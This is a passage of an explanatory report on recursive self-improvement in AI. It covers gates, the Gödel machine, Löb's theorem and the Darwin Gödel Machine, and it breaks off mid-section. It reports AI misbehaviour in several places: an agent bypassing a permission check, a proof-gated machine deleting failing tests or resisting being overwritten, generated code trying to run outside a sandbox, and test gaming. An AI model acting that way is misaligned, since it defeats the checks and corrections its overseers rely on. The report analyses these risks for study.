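# Recursive self-improvement in AI with a test at every generation

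## What recursive self-improvement is and what a gate does

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system changes itself or its successor in ways that improve the ability to make further changes. The changes may be to the system's code, its training, or its weights, which are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. In the gated form, each change must pass a check, called a gate, before the next change builds on it. The check can be a mathematical proof, a score on test tasks, a statistical comparison or a person's review. It exists because mistakes persist. A bad change makes the system worse and may also make it worse at finding its next change.

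The idea is about as old as the field. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, notes that the 1956 Dartmouth conference proposed self-improvement as a topic of study. The mathematician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he expected these machines to design all the later ones, and he based his argument for an "intelligence explosion" on that step. The vocabulary came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) already uses "seed AI" and "recursive self-enhancement". In a 2007 chapter that Cunningham quotes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Yudkowsky described a seed AI as one designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".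 *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with the distinction the definition depends on, between a system getting better at its tasks and getting better at improving.

Self-improving programs have had gates almost from the start. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules, in effect acting as the gate. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, the gate was a proof instead of a user.

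### The loop, step by step

One round of the process, called a generation, starts from the incumbent, the version of the system currently in use. The incumbent proposes a change, perhaps after studying its own failures, and applying that change to a copy produces a candidate. The gate is the rule for accepting or rejecting the candidate. If the candidate is accepted, it becomes the new incumbent; otherwise, the next generation starts from the old one.

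Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, divide a round of self-improvement into three separate operations. An updater draws a set of possible changes from the system's current state S(t) and its recent experience. An evaluator guides the choice of one change, Δ. A final step commits it, so that S(t+1) = F(S(t), Δ). This formula applies whether or not the committed change is an improvement.

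This example of the loop uses a small coding agent and invented scores. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The model is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed, and the agent may edit only its harness. The gate runs each candidate on 200 programming tasks and accepts it if it solves at least five more than the incumbent.

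| Generation | Proposed change to the harness | Incumbent solves | Candidate solves | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the project's tests after every edit | 80 | 94 | Accepts |
| 2 | Replace the file-search tool | 94 | 91 | Rejects |
| 3 | Keep a log of past failures, sorted by cause | 94 | 101 | Accepts |

Because of the first change, the agent tests its edits from the second generation on, including edits to its own harness, so its later proposals are more likely to run. Nothing remains of the rejected search tool unless the designers keep an archive of earlier versions, including weaker ones, from which new changes can branch. The failure log helps the agent with the programming tasks and also helps it decide what to fix next.

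The gate measured only the programming tasks, though. A rise from 80 to 101 means the agent is better at coding, but it is at most indirect evidence that the agent is better at making improvements. A direct test would give the original and latest agents the same starting system, let each propose changes, and compare how many of the changes are good.

### What a system can change

Recursive self-improvement can change the harness, the weights, the training procedure that produces the weights, and the gate. Ren and colleagues describe an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness, which they call the scaffold. They define self-improvement as a lasting update to either one, driven by signals from the agent's own operation. Information held only in working memory during a task does not count. They find that harness edits are typically faster and easier to reverse, while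 weight updates require more resources and change behaviour more broadly.

A system rewrites itself most literally when it changes its harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, does this by editing its own code. *CARE* (2026) describes a working customer service agent that updates its weights instead. The system automatically reviews past conversations, traces errors and retrains the model, but a retrained model reaches customers only after it passes evaluation and deployment gates.

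Changes to the training procedure are rarer. They include new algorithms, new ways of choosing data and new reward rules, and they usually come from systems that do AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) gives AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program for discovering algorithms, as one example of a system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

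In self-rewarding training, a language model grades its own outputs and learns from the grades, so each update to the model also changes the grader. Gong and colleagues warn that an evaluator updated based on outputs it selected earlier may reinforce its own blind spots. The usual precaution is a protected verifier, a gate whose code, test data and records the system being tested cannot change.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. They classify 393 as work on improvement during deployment, which includes harness changes, and 340 as work on training with self-generated data or rewards. Another 318 concern evaluators, 139 concern automated research, and 60 cover theory, limits and safety. Nearly all of this work is what they call bounded, meaning that the system changes while an external standard of "better" stays fixed. Open-ended self-improvement, in which the system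 also rewrites the standard or the machinery of improvement, is rare in the literature. The counts cover only papers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that practice inside the leading AI companies is visible only through what the companies publish. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a narrower survey of robots and other agents with bodies, reports a similar pattern. Most of the systems it reviews improve themselves, but few change the improvement process.

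### What does and does not count

Recursive self-improvement requires that a system make a lasting change and that the change improve its ability to make further changes. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) summarizes the second requirement by saying that the system "gets better at getting better".

Ordinary training fails the second part because the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights stays the same, even as the model improves at its tasks. Adding hardware fails too. Yampolskiy points out that almost any system runs better with more memory, and that the gain would qualify only if the system engineered a faster kind of memory rather than buying more of the old kind.

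A model that drafts an answer, criticises it and writes a better one fails the first part, because nothing remains once the episode ends. Gong and colleagues call this local improvement. It is also weak without outside feedback. Chen and colleagues cite the finding that language models then largely cannot correct their own reasoning, and sometimes make a correct answer worse.

The harder cases lie in between. An agent that saves useful tricks for later passes the first part, and most current systems of this kind pass only that part. The invented coding agent probably passes both, since it uses its coding skill to edit itself, though this is uncertain. Gong and colleagues reach a similar view of a real self-improving coding agent that revised its own control code and scored higher on benchmarks. In their view, whether its changes were recursive depends on how they affected its later updates,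 which benchmark gains alone cannot establish.

Recursion does not guarantee continued improvement. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it stops improving. He reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that escape such diminishing returns. That seems a mistake, because we don't know whether any system can escape them, and a definition shouldn't presuppose the answer.

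Whether a company that uses AI to help build its next model counts as recursively self-improving depends on what "the system" means. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Claude alone does not qualify, because people still choose the research directions and decide what to train. The company and its models together qualify once better models speed up the work of making better models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that, on either reading, AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

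### Whether there is a "self"

That last case underlies a standing objection to the term. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is, since any real loop includes people, chips and data as well as a model. Something has to generate the signal that separates better from worse, and something has to revise that signal when it stops being useful. Salvaggio doubts that a model can yet do this for itself, and compares a sealed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Yampolskiy had earlier argued that little of the original code may survive after enough generations, so it is unclear what has been improving. He suggested, perhaps half seriously, reading the phrase as "recursive source-code improvement".

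The best reply is to stop looking for a self and measure the feedback. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats recursive self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, which may have people inside it. He defines a reproduction number:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI research ability raises the productivity of later research. The fraction χ, between 0 and 1, is how much of that benefit survives evaluation, integration and the rest of the development pipeline. σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. With invented values of a = 2 and σ = 1, R is 0.8 if the pipeline passes on 40% of the benefit and 1.2 if it passes on 60%. The formula is the same whether a person or a program performs any particular step.

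Writers still disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, observed in July that everyone who uses the term means some feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement. Some writers apply it to any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, or for growth with no human involvement. The METR researchers stopped using it as a technical term and asked how strong the feedback is. The paper behind their note, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough calculation in which the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

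Burtsev's reply works for questions about speed, but it does less to address Salvaggio's worry about where a trustworthy signal comes from, because the formula takes the quality of evaluation as an input. A gated process also needs a clear boundary between the gate and whatever the system can alter, wherever the other boundaries fall. Chen and colleagues sort improvement loops by who checks changes at that boundary. In some loops, a person reviews every change. In others, automatic checks score the changes while people audit the results and control deployment. *CARE* and most of the literature fall into this second group. In the third group, the system validates and applies its own changes with no human review.

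### Two errors and two jobs

A gate can make two kinds of error. It can accept a candidate that is no better than the incumbent (a false acceptance), or reject one that is better. Its true positive rate is the share of better candidates that it accepts. Chance can cause either error. If the coding agent's score varies by a few tasks from one run to the next, the search tool rejected at 91 against 94 may have been a small improvement.

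False acceptances make up a larger share of accepted changes when good ideas are scarce. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an agent proposes 100 changes, of which 10 are real improvements. The gate accepts 8 of those 10, a true positive rate of 80%, and wrongly accepts 9 of the other 90, a false positive rate of 10%. More than half of the 17 accepted changes are then useless or harmful, even though the gate seems fairly accurate.

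A gate may also check either that a candidate performs better or that it is safe, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, saves the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high task score and keeps using the trick. A model trained on that agent's work may then inherit the shortcut. If the seven extra tasks in the invented agent's third generation had come from a trick like this, the performance gate would still have accepted the candidate. A safety gate has to test for the bypass itself, and its false acceptances are the unsafe candidates it lets through, however well they score.

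A later generation can often undo a change that merely failed to help, but an unsafe system may do damage that no later version can reverse. This is a reason to make safety gates strict, but a gate that rejects everything prevents all progress along with all false acceptances. Even a moderately stricter gate can stop progress. If the coding agent's gate had required 15 extra tasks instead of five, it would have rejected both of the changes that worked, and the agent would still be solving 80 tasks.

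## Proof as the gate: the Gödel machine and the problem of trusting a successor

The strictest gate anyone has proposed is a mathematical proof. A valid proof from true premises rules out false acceptances, whereas a candidate can pass a test by luck. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes how a self-improving system with such a gate would operate. Schmidhuber named the system after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 that a formal system can contain statements about its own proofs.

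### How the Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine is a computer whose software, p, starts with two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, possibly a mediocre one, that acts on the world. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a rewrite of p and a proof that the rewrite is worth making. A rewrite may change anything in p, including the proof searcher.

"Worth making" refers to a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to the machine's situation. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

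u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here s is the contents of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward it receives at time step t, and T is its last step. E is the average over the ways the environment might behave. Designers could use any other goal they can write formally, such as the worst-case reward. Searching for proofs uses up part of the machine's life, so u also accounts for the time spent searching.

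The proofs start from axioms, statements that the machine takes as given. Schmidhuber sorts them into six groups.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each computing step changes the memory | A counter goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere |
| Reward | The costs of computing and acting, and which inputs count as reward | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
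| Environment | How the world may respond to the machine | The world follows some computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability and statistics | The usual rules for conditional probability |
| Initial state | What the memory held at the start, including p itself | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 at the first step |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for u |

Schmidhuber argues that software containing a full description of itself, though seemingly circular, is no stranger than a program that prints its own text.

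The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only with a fixed set of instructions, such as adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier theorems, or recording the current contents of part of memory as a theorem, so no proof can contain an invalid step. The searcher divides its time among the programs according to probabilities set in advance, which favour short programs. If there are 10 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10^20 of the time. This search is far too slow to be practical, but the searcher is part of p, so the machine may replace it with a faster one after proving that the change is worthwhile.

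The gate is a single statement, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u(switch to the new program at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes time. Once the searcher has a proof, a built-in routine confirms that t₁ has not passed and hands control to the new program. Schmidhuber also describes a looser gate with ≥ instead of >, which admits changes that merely do no harm.

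### Why an accepted rewrite is optimal, and in what sense

Schmidhuber argues that the machine would not miss better improvements by taking the first one it found. The right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of not switching. If the machine does not switch, it goes on searching, so this value already includes every better rewrite that the search would later find.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 1 unit of reward an hour. The searcher finds a rewrite that earns 3 units an hour but deletes the searcher, so switching is worth 3,000. If another 100 hours of searching would produce a rewrite that earns 5 units an hour, waiting is worth 100 + 900 × 5 = 4,600. The target theorem is then false, so it cannot be proved from true axioms. If the better rewrite is 600 hours away, waiting is worth 600 + 400 × 5 = 2,600, and the machine should switch. A version of the 3-unit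 rewrite that kept the searcher would beat waiting in both cases, since the machine would earn more while it searched.

The same comparison covers rewrites of the proof searcher. It weighs the improvements a new searcher would find against those it would miss, so a proof of the target theorem accounts for the effect on all later rewrites. In Schmidhuber's extreme example, the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever as fast as possible, and the machine may delete its proof searcher, which also removes the gate. A Gödel machine has no protected verifier. Once it has replaced its searcher, the only justification for later generations is the proof it made before the replacement.

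Here, "optimal" means only that an accepted rewrite is better than waiting for whatever this searcher would find from these axioms. A much better program may exist that the searcher would never reach. Schmidhuber's theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but what they imply about utility has to be true as well. Consistent axioms can still describe the wrong computer or the wrong world, and a machine that starts from them can prove a false statement about its own utility.

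The machine also has to pass over any good rewrite that it cannot prove good. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that some such loss is unavoidable. For any automatic gate that always finishes with a yes or a no, the paper constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself. The candidate behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either answer is wrong. A gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time cannot exist either, because an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer.

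Such a candidate is contrived, and a cautious gate could reject any program that appears to contain a copy of the gate. This keeps false acceptances at zero but lowers the true positive rate, a tradeoff the Gödel machine makes. Schmidhuber adds that such undecidability results concern infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. Moser and colleagues agree that limits help. A gate that scores candidates over a fixed number of steps and chooses from a finite list can find an improvement in that score whenever the list contains one. But they construct a chain of updates in which every update raises the fixed-step score and lowers the true score.

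### Why nobody has built one

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and incompleteness is not the main reason. A coding agent might propose to give itself a new tool for checking each code change before submitting it. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* lists a similar addition among the changes that the company's agent made to itself. Despite its name, that agent relies on tests rather than proofs to evaluate its changes.

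To prove the target theorem for the new tool, the agent would need to establish how often its language model writes faulty code, how often the tool catches the fault, and how the model responds to the warning. The hardware axioms describe every multiplication the model performs, so one could derive its output for a given input, but the derivation would take at least as many steps as running the model. The target theorem also concerns inputs that nobody has seen yet, and it depends on which tasks people will send and how their software behaves. Nobody has axioms for that. The proof must also compare the tool with everything the agent might find by searching longer.

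An engineer could shorten the proof by adding an axiom. Suppose the agent has tried the tool on 200 tasks, and the axiom states that future tasks come from the same distribution. The agent could then prove that the tool probably helps, but the proof would rest mostly on the test results and the new axiom. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects that proof-based agents rely on arbitrary prior probabilities about the environment, so their proofs about it are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Schmidhuber had answered a milder form of this objection by pointing out that machine learning papers are full of proofs about uncertain environments. Uncertainty does not rule out proof, but Hibbard's objection still holds because such a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions. Most working systems skip the proof and use the statistics directly.

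Better theorem provers would not remove this difficulty, because the premises are missing. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) shows how much premises matter with a small example. An agent learns a yes-or-no rule about whole numbers by asking a teacher, and must determine when it can safely stop asking. Suppose its designers guarantee that the rule picks some of a number's last three binary digits and checks whether their sum is odd. Three well-chosen questions then settle the answer for every number, but asking about 3, 5 and 6 leaves two possible rules, which disagree about the number 1. The three well-chosen answers amount to a proof only because of the guarantee about the rule's form, and Lu shows that no general procedure can extract such guarantees from arbitrary programs.

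Proof gates work where people can supply exact premises. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, presents a small programming-language interpreter that can change its own rules while it runs. Each change must come with a proof that it is a conservative extension, which means that it adds behaviour without altering what existing programs do. Lean, a program for checking proofs, must accept the proof. One accepted change makes a number act as a multiplier when it stands where a function would, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. Amin argues that language models could write both the changes and the proofs, because only the small proof checker has to be trustworthy. This guarantee is much weaker than Schmidhuber's, because the proof shows that a change preserves existing behaviour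 but not that the change is useful.

### Reasoning about a successor

Even if someone supplied all the axioms, a problem of logic would remain, because a self-improving system has to approve successors that will make their own decisions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, put this problem at the centre of its research in the 2010s. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on "Vingean reflection", which means reasoning about a more intelligent future version of oneself. Such reasoning has to be abstract, because an incumbent that could predict in detail what its successor would do would already be as capable as the successor. The essay *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and that it searched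 for moves effectively, even though they could not predict its moves.

The incumbent therefore cannot check its successor's actions one by one. It needs a general argument that whatever the successor does will be safe. Fallenstein and Soares considered expected utility maximization, the standard model of rational choice, unsuited to studying this problem because it does not reflect this limit on the incumbent. They turned to agents that use formal proofs. They conceded that real systems were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but considered proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning.

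### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, is an obstacle to the general argument. It applies to any formal theory T strong enough to express arithmetic and describe its own proofs. The theorem states that whenever T can prove the sentence "if T proves P, then P is true", T can also prove P.

This is surprising, because mathematicians routinely assume that whatever their theory proves is true. The theorem implies that a consistent theory can prove this assumption about itself only for statements it can already prove. For example, let P be "0 = 1". If T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent T cannot prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

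The proof is short. Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Gödel's technique for self-reference supplies a sentence S that is equivalent, within T, to "if T proves S, then P". Now reason inside T:

1. Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves "if T proves S, then P", since that is equivalent to S.
2. If T proves S, T can also prove that it does so. Combining this with step 1, T proves P.
3. By the assumption, P is then true.
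4. Steps 1 to 3 establish "if T proves S, then P", which is S itself. So T proves S.
5. T can verify that it has proved S, and P follows from step 4.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an incumbent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is considering a faster candidate that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The argument for accepting the candidate seems simple. The candidate will prove in T that each action is safe before taking it, so each action it takes will be safe.

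Löb's theorem blocks the step from "the candidate has proved this action safe" to "this action is safe." To take that step, the incumbent must prove in T that "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action the candidate might take. T can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe, and checking every possible action in advance would require predicting the candidate's behavior in detail. The incumbent therefore cannot approve a candidate merely because the candidate proves its actions safe in the same theory.

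Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) and called it the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it builds successors that share its essential properties and build more successors like themselves, the way identical tiles cover a floor. Weaver observes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that the agent cannot affirm the soundness even of the reasoning it uses before the modification, so the obstacle does not depend on the successor being new or strange.

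Adding the missing step to T as an axiom makes matters worse, because by Löb's theorem T would then prove every statement, including that a disastrous action is safe. According to *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), an agent may make obviously bad modifications if its methods of reasoning about itself are so strong that they become inconsistent, and it cannot make even obviously good ones if those methods are too weak.

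The Gödel machine does not obviously escape this problem. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But finding proofs sooner is valuable only if the rewrites they justify are improvements, and showing that again requires the step from "the axioms prove it" to "it is true". Löb's theorem leaves his optimality result intact, because that result concerns rewrites that pass the gate, but it suggests that few rewrites of the most interesting kind would pass.

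### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way around this problem is to give the successor a weaker theory. Adding to T the axiom that everything T proves is true produces a stronger theory, and an agent using it can approve successors that reason in T. Repeating the step produces a sequence of theories, each strong enough to justify trusting the one before it. An agent that starts with the fifth theory above T can approve a successor that uses the fourth, and so on down to T. After those five handovers, no weaker theory in the sequence remains. Each generation also reasons with a weaker theory than its parent, which is odd for a system meant to improve itself.

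Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid the decline. As Weaver describes them, each is an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none has less deductive power than a level fixed at the start. The constructions do not show how the agents' reasoning could grow stronger. Limiting the agents to short proofs does not help much, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and time.

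Weaver's work suggests restricting which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite, though the restricted parts then cannot improve. This may be the least limiting way around the obstacle for a gated system, because a protected verifier already imposes a similar restriction. The proof checker in Amin's interpreter stays fixed while proposals change around it, and people can judge its reliability using mathematics from outside the system. The obstacle returns if the system tries to replace the checker on its own authority.

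Other proposals change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which most models of agents in game theory and computer science rest, become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about themselves. It offers two replacements that avoid this. But Löb's theorem follows from only a few rules, each of which seems harmless, and a logic that keeps both self-reference and trust in its own conclusions has to weaken at least one of them.

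*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the problem demands too much trust. If agent A believes a logic is sound, it can rely on what agent B proves in that logic, even if B doesn't share that belief. A critic replied that A then trusts agents who use the logic but not agents who also hold A's beliefs about it, so A still cannot trust itself. The essay seems right about a single handover. But in recursive self-improvement B must also approve a successor, and to do so on the same grounds, B would itself have to believe the logic is sound.

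The most promising route may be to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. Such an agent can regard its successor as very probably reliable, but it has to accept some chance of error at each handover, which a valid proof would have excluded.

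Researchers dispute how much the obstacle matters in practice. Hibbard notes that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning, after the field had moved away from logic. Even Yudkowsky, in *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI*, the post that announced the 2013 paper, wrote that the value of the work for building safe AI was "neither obvious nor certain". He defended it as a problem precise enough to show whether a proposed solution works, which seems fair. Current systems do not approve their successors by proof, so Löb's theorem does not constrain them directly, but it does count against any plan in which a system eventually certifies its own replacement gate with the certainty of a proof.

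### What a proof would secure

Even a Gödel machine with true axioms and no Löbian obstacle would improve only as measured by its stated utility function, u. Suppose a coding agent's engineers define u as the share of automated tests that pass in its customers' projects. Deleting failing tests raises that share. The agent could validly prove this, and the gate would then accept a rewrite that makes the agent delete failing tests whenever it finds them.

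Schmidhuber points out that the machine cannot simply adopt a bogus utility function that promises enormous rewards, because it may change its utility function only after proving that the change is better according to the present one. This keeps the goal from drifting over many generations, whether the goal was chosen well or badly. If the engineers realize they chose badly and propose a corrected u, the machine will adopt it only if the correction raises the share of passing tests, which it probably would not.

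The engineers could try to overwrite the machine's memory themselves. But Schmidhuber's example formula counts all the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, including any it gains by extending that life. A rewrite that helped the machine avoid being overwritten could therefore also satisfy the target theorem.

Designers could add safety conditions to u, provided they can state them exactly. They can do so for some narrow properties, such as Amin's requirement that existing programs keep their meaning, or a limit on how much a network's behaviour may change when its weights change slightly. But nobody has a formal statement of what people want from a coding agent, let alone from a more general system.

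## Benchmark tests as the gate: agents that rewrite their own code

Most working self-improving systems replace the proof with a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically marked tasks, and use a candidate's score as evidence that it is better. Coding agents suit this approach because their harness is itself code. An agent that gets better at editing software should also get better at editing itself, so one benchmark might measure both abilities. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a key assumption of its system.

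The systems below all keep their language models frozen. They differ mainly in which versions later changes can build on, and that choice has large effects.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer and Gödel Agent

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, was an early demonstration that a language model could improve the program that calls it. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks GPT-4 for better versions of the code, and returns the version that scores highest. They then gave the improver its own source code to work on:

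Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model. The scoring function û averages the scores of the solutions that a candidate improver produces on ordinary programming tasks. Each round keeps one improver.

The main task was to infer a hidden rule about bit strings from examples, some of which were mislabeled. Over five runs with GPT-4, the average score on new instances rose during the first three rounds. One of the resulting improvers also outperformed the original on five other tasks. It raised the score on 3-SAT, a type of logic problem, from 21.2% to 75.1%, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%.

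The gate was the weak point. The code that picks the best candidate is part of the improver, so any round can rewrite it. When most of GPT-3.5's proposals were harmful, the loop could settle on an improver that returned its input unchanged, and progress stopped. The scoring function was also faulty, and it recorded an accuracy of more than 1,000% when one candidate returned its predictions in an unexpected array shape. In a separate test of 10,000 attempts to improve the original program, 0.42% of GPT-4's attempts contained code to run outside the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain the code.

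*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that has no outside gate. The agent rewrites its own code in memory while it runs, including the code that decides what to change next. It can check its score on practice problems, but nothing forces it to undo a harmful change. With GPT-3.5, it scored 64.2% on a set of multilingual mathematics problems, compared with 28.0% for the step-by-step prompting it started from. In 100 further trials on the same kind of problem, 92 had temporary drops in performance and 14 finished worse than they began. Four ended unexpectedly, usually because the agent had broken its own improvement code.

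A version without restrictions reached 90.6%, mainly by calling a more powerful model, GPT-4o, rather than through a better agent design. The score was real, so a benchmark gate would have accepted the change.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its tests and records outside the code that its agents can edit. This prevents a bad edit from disabling the search, but an agent can still game a test, as Sakana AI found in a side experiment.

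Zhang and colleagues start with a single coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing files and replacing their entire contents. Every later agent descends from this one, and an archive stores each working version.

Each iteration begins by choosing a parent from the archive at random, with these weights:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

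Here s is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor gives more weight to high scorers, and the second gives more weight to agents the search has explored little. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total.

Applying this rule to the invented coding agent from the start of this report shows how much it differs from a strict gate. Its gate rejected the new search tool, which scored 91 against the incumbent's 94. The Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept all three versions made up to that point:

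| Version | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of being the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Runs tests after every edit | 47% | 1 | 0.213 | 29% |
| Adds the new search tool | 45.5% | 0 | 0.389 | 53% |

The version that the strict gate rejected is now the most likely parent, because its score is only slightly lower and nothing has branched from it yet.

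Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, looks for something to change. It reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the benchmark's hidden tests for that task and the test results. It then proposes one general improvement, written as a feature request. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, as it would any other programming job. o1 itself never improves, but Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental reason why the agent could not do the diagnosis too. Showing o1 the hidden tests creates a risk that it will pass on answers, though the researchers found no sign of this when they inspected the logs and code changes.

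Agents are tested in stages because testing is expensive. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source software, each new agent first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts another 50. Running these 60 tasks costs about $350. An agent that solves more than 40% of them and ranks in the archive's top two attempts 140 more, for a total of 200. The first 60 tasks all come from two Python projects, Django and Sphinx, so most agents in the search are tested on only a narrow sample of programming work.

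To enter the archive, a new agent only has to compile and still be able to edit a codebase. Its score affects how much testing it gets and how often it becomes a parent, but a low score does not exclude it. Almost half of the candidates in the SWE-bench run still failed to qualify, since 51.3% kept the ability to edit code.

### Results and transfer

After 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%, matching the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. Zhang and colleagues also ran a separate search on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, and the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50-task sample used during that search. Some of the gap between those two scores is probably luck, since picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones.

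Many of the changes improved the agent's tools and working methods. It learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a single passage instead of rewriting the whole file. Later versions attempted a task several times, used the results of earlier attempts in later ones, and had a model choose the best solution.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the evolved agents with other language models and on the benchmark that each search had not used:

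| Evolved on | Tested with or on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

They conclude that the improvements are general. That seems right for the agent evolved on SWE-bench, but the one evolved on Polyglot gained little when tested with another model or on another benchmark. Transfer between programming languages worked better. An agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as one evolved on all six.

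One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The scores are now out of date because newer models have saturated SWE-bench. A year later, the starting agent in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solved 68.3% of a 60-task sample before it had changed itself. The more lasting evidence from Zhang and colleagues' experiment comes from the versions in which they removed one part of the system at a time.

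### What recursion and the archive add

The experiments included three reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent makes every modification, so better coding agents never make any. Another has no archive and always modifies the latest working agent. The third keeps the archive but always branches from the highest-scoring agent.
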